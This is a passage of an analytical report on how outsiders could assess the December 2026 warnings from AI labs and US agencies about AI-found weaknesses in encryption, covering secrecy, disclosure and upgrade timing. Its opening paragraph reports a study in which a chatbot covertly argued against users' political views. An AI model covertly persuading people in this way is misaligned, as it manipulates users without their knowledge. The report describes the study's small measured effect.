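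A survey also ensures that people notice the warning, while real news does not. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use in everyday life. For some voters, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation in a survey moved it by 0.36. In 40% of cases, the subject never came up. If only one Kenyan in ten notices the agency's warning, an effect of 0.3 in the survey becomes an average effect of 0.03 across the country. Real news also brings replies, such as a foreign ministry's denial the next day, so one group should read the warning together with the likely denial.

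There are too few hospital managers for an experiment with thousands of participants, but the agency can still learn from a real warning when it sends one. Germany has roughly 1,900 hospitals. All of them should get the same facts and the same harmless test for the flaw, but a random half could get a covering letter from the BSI and the rest one from the Americans. Counting how many hospitals run the test within two days would measure what managers do rather than what they say in a survey. If about half of the hospitals ran the test, the comparison could reliably detect a difference of six or seven percentage points between the two letters. Kenya has fewer hospitals, so only a larger difference could be detected there.

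## A full case: the encryption warnings of December 2026

In the nine days from 30 November 2026, two American developers and several government agencies made claims about risks to encryption, some alarming and some reassuring. Encryption scrambles data so that only the intended recipient can read it. Post-quantum cryptography, the proposed replacement for today's most common methods, relies on mathematical problems that researchers expect to be too hard even for future quantum computers.

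Anthropic published some of the findings behind these claims. Anthropic and OpenAI reported others privately to the US government, so people abroad could check only one of the two warnings.

### The lattice papers of 30 November

Before either warning, people were speculating that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, a 55-year-old mathematical problem with large implications for encryption (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. One described a theoretical attack that an unreleased model had found, and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. Because the papers were public, a mathematician in any country could examine the reasoning instead of trusting Anthropic.

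Anthropic showed the results to the US government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, before publishing them, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The panel had its assessment ready at once. It found that the attack did not break the American post-quantum standards, expected the attack to improve, and advised organisations to keep moving to those standards. Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, concluded that using the findings would take far more computing power than is realistic, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI speeds up Europe's post-quantum encryption race* (2026).

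Anthropic's description was close to the panel's: the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Some security experts still objected to the announcement, pointing out that useful quantum computers are years away.

The company also had a track record on this subject. In July, one of its models had helped find a weakness in HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, and HAWK's designers withdrew the proposal. They had more reason than anyone to dispute the finding, so their withdrawal is good evidence that it was correct.

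### An alarm and a reassurance on the same day

On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA told owners, operators and vendors of America's most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It wrote that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use, but did not name the companies or the encryption.

The agency signed a second statement that day with CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, and ONCD, the White House's cyber office. The three wrote that the recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption concerned. Eight companies then backed the call for faster upgrades. Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle.

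The NSA's separate release also contained the words "significant threat". *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Herald, attributed that threat to the companies' discoveries. But in the passage quoted in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026), the words seem to cover the discoveries together with older concerns about quantum computers.

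The NSA's two statements are compatible, because a threat can be serious in the long run without being immediate or widespread. The agencies did not explain this, and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

Some editors chose headlines that went further than the agencies had. According to Tangermann's headline, the NSA said that someone had broken a major encryption protocol. The NSA had not said this, and his article acknowledges that no company had announced such a breakthrough. InoSMI (2026), a Russian state-owned site that translates foreign news, published the agencies' joint statement under a headline about secret American data being in danger, which left out the statement's reassurance.

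Specialists had to guess too. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, by the American privacy and security researcher Soghoian (2026), collects some of their guesses. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing, and advised people to assume that both of the main methods protecting the web were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. The security writer Bruce Schneier passed on a claim, from a source he considered reliable, that one common method was broken, but he noted that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.

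Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected encryption library, tried to infer the affected method from the list of methods that the NSA told operators to remove. His reasoning may be right, but Matishak and Martin report that all of the listed methods already lacked approval for national security systems. The NSA therefore had an ordinary reason to list them, which makes the list a weaker clue.

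### Statements from NIST, Britain and the companies

NIST, which sets American civilian encryption standards, posted a short statement late on 3 December but did not link to it from its home page. NIST said it had assessed the research that Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also told organisations to speed up their upgrades and promised an earlier date for retiring older methods. Soghoian points out that this confidence appears to concern only the published lattice papers. NIST said nothing specific about the undisclosed findings.

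The clearest early statement came from Britain's NCSC, which the NSA had briefed. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agency also distinguished the discovery from the lattice papers, saying it concerned other algorithms now in use. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat.

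On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the American warning had referred to their findings. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Both would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027 instead of several years later.

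The White House shared the companies' statement along with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Caputo and colleagues describe this as a coordinated effort to calm people after a week of mixed messages. An unnamed American official told them that nobody needed to hoard food.

Bitcoin owners had a particular reason to worry, because digital signatures prove who may spend each coin. The price had closed near $59,600 on Tuesday 1 December, after the lattice papers but before the agencies' warning. On Saturday it rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 within three minutes of the companies' statement, then fell back to about $43,200 that afternoon, 28% below Tuesday's close. The companies had offered reassurance without saying whether the weaknesses affected bitcoin, which was what its owners most wanted to know.

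### The reported pause in research

Much less is certain about what the NSA asked the companies to do. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026), The Information reported that OpenAI had halted work on possible breakthroughs in the mathematics behind encryption at the agency's request. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives a broader account without naming a source. VandeHei writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling officials since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress. They had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. By his account, the government then asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. He could not establish whether all three companies paused.

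The Next Web repeated this account the same day in Constantin's *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (2026), but said it had not verified the account, so its article added no evidence.

Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA was considering rules for such research. The rules might require security clearances for sensitive work, limit what commercial users could do, and let the agency see significant findings first. Accounts of this report differ. Soghoian writes that the NSA had already shut down the companies' research. Alspach describes the restrictions as possibilities, but adds that, according to a Reuters source, Google had largely stopped its research in November and Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October.

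A later Reuters summary supports parts of both accounts. In The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), Reuters says it had reported that the companies paused under pressure from the NSA and that the agency was still weighing the rules. The reports of a pause may all be true, but they rely largely on anonymous sources, and several reporters may have spoken to the same people.

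On 8 December the NSA responded that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their work on cryptography, according to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If the NSA had made no such request, it could easily have said so. Its silence is only mild evidence for the reports, however, because intelligence agencies often decline to confirm or deny false claims.

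### Reactions outside the United States

European officials mostly accepted the practical advice. Times of Suriname's *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* reports that Europe joined the American call on 3 December, while British and German agencies agreed there was no immediate threat. Officials thought faster upgrades worthwhile, but each agency could have reached that view without examining the undisclosed findings, since upgrading made sense before anyone had heard of them.

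European experts raised a different worry. The Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026), summarising a Politico article, reports that they fear depending on American intelligence if Washington restricts access to research on AI and codebreaking. Someone who fully accepts the discovery can share this worry, because if the weakness is real, it matters more that a foreign spy agency learned of it first and could decide who else would know.

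The fear also has a recent political background. In August, *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust* (Scott, 2026) described a wide loss of trust between Brussels and Washington. For European officials, the turning point was the White House's attempt to annex Greenland early in the year, not a dispute over technology, so even a flawless statement about encryption could not have restored that trust.

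The South African columnist Vegter (2026) considers the scare overblown and the NSA's push to control research the greater concern in *Encryption isn't broken. The way AI labs handled it is*. Encryption was not broken in the sense that criminals could read everyone's messages, but the headline is stronger than the public evidence allows, because neither Vegter nor most other commentators could see what the companies had found. "No known practical attack" would have been a safer claim.

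These officials, experts and journalists are not a sample of public opinion. A proper poll on the 2 December warnings would hardly have been ready by 8 December, and earlier surveys could not have asked about them. The fall in bitcoin shows that some traders were frightened, but traders are an unusual group, and the price does not show what they believed about the NSA. We do not know whether people in Kenya or Germany trusted the warning, or even noticed it.

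### What the comparison can show

Outsiders settled the main question about the lattice papers almost immediately, but they were still arguing about the undisclosed findings a week after the warning. Publication may not fully explain this difference, because the two cases also differed in several other ways.

| | Lattice papers | Undisclosed findings |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption concerned | The replacement for today's common methods | Some methods already in use |
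| Who announced them | Anthropic | American agencies |
| Who could examine them | Anyone | The companies, the US government and people they briefed |
| First outside verdict | The same day, from a panel of cryptographers | Within days, from a British agency that the NSA had briefed |
| Likely harm from full publication | Small | Possibly large |

If the companies had published the undisclosed findings in full, a panel might have confirmed within hours that a common method was weak. People might then have been better informed but also more alarmed. The calm after the lattice papers was probably due in large part to what the panel found, as well as to its ability to check the papers.

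The comparison does at least show that a panel can assess findings without the public seeing them, since Anthropic's reviewers read the lattice papers while they were still secret. The American agencies could have asked the same panel, with some members from other countries, to examine the undisclosed findings under a promise of secrecy. The panel could then have published a few sentences on whether the weaknesses were real, how close they were to practical use and whether the replacement was safe. Soghoian understands that some experts did learn the details but had to promise silence. If so, the public lost much of the benefit of those experts knowing.

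### How much a distant reader should believe

Suppose a bank's security manager in Jakarta read everything available on 8 December. She could be fairly sure that the weaknesses existed, because the two competing companies had both confirmed their findings in writing and the NCSC, which employs capable mathematicians, had called the discovery valid. But she should not count the American agencies, the NCSC and the companies as separate sources, because the agencies learned of the findings from the companies, and the NCSC learned of them from the NSA. She could not tell whether the British had checked the mathematics themselves.

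The companies' decision to upgrade by mid-2027 is a costly signal, since moving large systems years ahead of schedule is expensive. It is better evidence of their concern than the wording of their warnings. Outsiders can also partly check the promise by looking at which kind of encryption a company's public servers offer.

She can also use that deadline to judge how urgent the danger is. The reassurances of 5 December came from people who wanted to prevent panic, and they might have used similar words if the threat had been closer. But companies that expected attacks within weeks would not give themselves until mid-2027, even with an earlier date for critical systems. The schedule therefore supports the claim that there is no immediate threat.

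She had no good evidence about which methods were affected. The guesses by Valsorda and Schneier's source were reason enough to ask her suppliers questions, but not to tell customers that a particular method had failed. She also could not know how long the US government had held the information. VandeHei's sources put the first conversations in the summer, but the companies would say only that the discoveries came "in recent months".

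### Who should have spoken

The NSA was a poor choice to speak to the world about encryption because of its part in the trapdoor that the Snowden documents helped expose. Soghoian writes that many cryptographers regard it as a malicious actor, yet it gave the public more useful technical information than any other official body did. He argues that NIST should speak for the US government instead, and that cryptographers should get briefings and permission to talk.

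He is right about the cryptographers. Respected cryptographers from several countries who had seen the findings would have been more persuasive than NIST to people outside the United States, and would have given them better grounds for belief. NIST would be an improvement on the NSA because it does not spy on anyone, but it is still an American agency, and it once approved the NSA's compromised random-number method. Its statement of 3 December also avoided the question most people were asking, and a better-known messenger with nothing to add would not have helped.

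The agencies' joint statement reads as if it were meant only for Americans. It refers to "the American people" at least five times and praises American leadership in technology, though people everywhere use the affected encryption. A sentence telling other countries whom to contact would have been more useful to a bank in Jakarta than the praise. Clayton's statement on 5 December did at least mention the interests of "the world".

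### Whether the secrecy was justified

The companies and agencies had strong reasons to withhold the method. An update can fix a flaw in one program, but replacing a mathematical method across the internet takes years. Publishing how to exploit a weakness at the start of that work would help attackers long before most defenders had finished. Rivals who learned even the name of the affected method would know where to look. A foreign government might also steal detailed findings from a company, so officials had reason to limit how many people held them.

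Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, argued in Fortune that week for careful disclosure but against slowing research. Her reason was that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their own defence. They had an obvious interest in continuing their research, but her argument does not depend on their motives.

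The disagreement depends largely on how soon someone else would make the same discoveries. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that a third could. They did not say whether they had found the same weakness. If it was the same one, it may not be very hard to find, and if not, there may be more to come. Either way, secrecy is likely to delay further discovery for only a limited time.

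Even a short delay can be valuable, because a year would let many organisations finish upgrading. But this is a better argument for guarding a known method of attack than for stopping the search for weaknesses, since defenders need that search to learn which systems to replace first. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that large companies and independent experts thought controls on research would harm national security. The independent experts' view is more informative, because the companies have a commercial interest in opposing controls.

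A rule giving the NSA a first look would be a particular problem for other countries because the agency could use a weakness before warning anyone, as it did for years with EternalBlue. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of weaknesses that had "always existed", and accepts that only people with access to classified information could say. Foreign governments would be more likely to accept a delay if the US promised to tell them about the weakness by a fixed date.

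None of these reasons required the agencies to be so vague. On 2 December they could have written that the discoveries were separate from the lattice papers and did not affect the recommended replacement. The companies disclosed both facts three days later with the government's involvement, evidently without revealing anything dangerous. Publishing a hash of the findings would also have had little downside, and would have let the companies prove later what they had known.

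### The order of the announcements

Those three days mattered because people had just heard two announcements that could seem to conflict. On Monday, Anthropic had said it was slightly less confident in the mathematics behind post-quantum cryptography. On Wednesday, the NSA urged its audience to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography because of unnamed discoveries. Someone who followed both announcements could easily conclude that the US government was recommending cryptography that AI had just weakened. Anyone who remembered the NSA's earlier trapdoor might suspect that the agency was doing this deliberately.

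The public evidence does not support that suspicion. Outside cryptographers had read the lattice papers and still recommended the new standards. NIST had chosen its main methods through an open international competition, and European researchers had designed much of the key-exchange method. But readers had to piece this together from several sources at a time when many were frightened. A single statement on 2 December could have begun with what was known and what was unaffected, then explained why upgrades were urgent, and ended with the date of the next update.

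Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) shows how much others had to explain. Its experts told businesses that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that they should still adopt new algorithms quickly. Three days later, Johnson's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) drew much the same two points from the companies' statement.

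### What the warning asked people to do

The advice to hurry and the claim of no immediate threat fit together once one considers how long data must stay secret. Spies can copy encrypted data now and read it when they are able to break the encryption, and the NSA wrote that adversaries were already collecting it. The Canadian cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years an upgrade will take, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the old method. There is a problem if

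*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a hospital in Nairobi must keep patient records secret for 20 years and needs three years to upgrade its encryption. The records it sends just before it finishes must stay secret until 23 years from now. If someone can break the old encryption ten years from now, any records that spies copied before the upgrade will become readable too early. Every month of delay exposes another month of records. A price list that must stay secret for only one day doesn't carry this risk, so the hospital can wait much longer to upgrade the system that sends it.

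The agencies gave people abroad little help in choosing a deadline. The NSA addressed owners of American national security systems. President Trump's June order gives US agencies until 2030 or 2031 to upgrade their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. Anthropic and OpenAI chose mid-2027 for themselves. NIST promised a revised timetable but did not say what it would be. A hospital manager in Nairobi could not tell which of these dates, if any, suited her hospital.

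Soghoian warns that a rushed upgrade would cost more than a planned one and could knock important systems offline. In many organisations, suppliers control much of the encryption, and finding out which suppliers may be the hardest part of the work, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. The manager's first step is therefore to list the systems that hold long-lived secrets and ask each supplier when it will support the new standards. She should also avoid buying equipment that cannot be upgraded, because it could need expensive replacement within a few years.

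As a further precaution, German and French cybersecurity agencies have for years recommended using an old method and a new one together, so that an attacker has to break both. The records would then stay protected if the undisclosed findings turn out to defeat the old method, or if someone first improves the lattice attack enough to break the new one.
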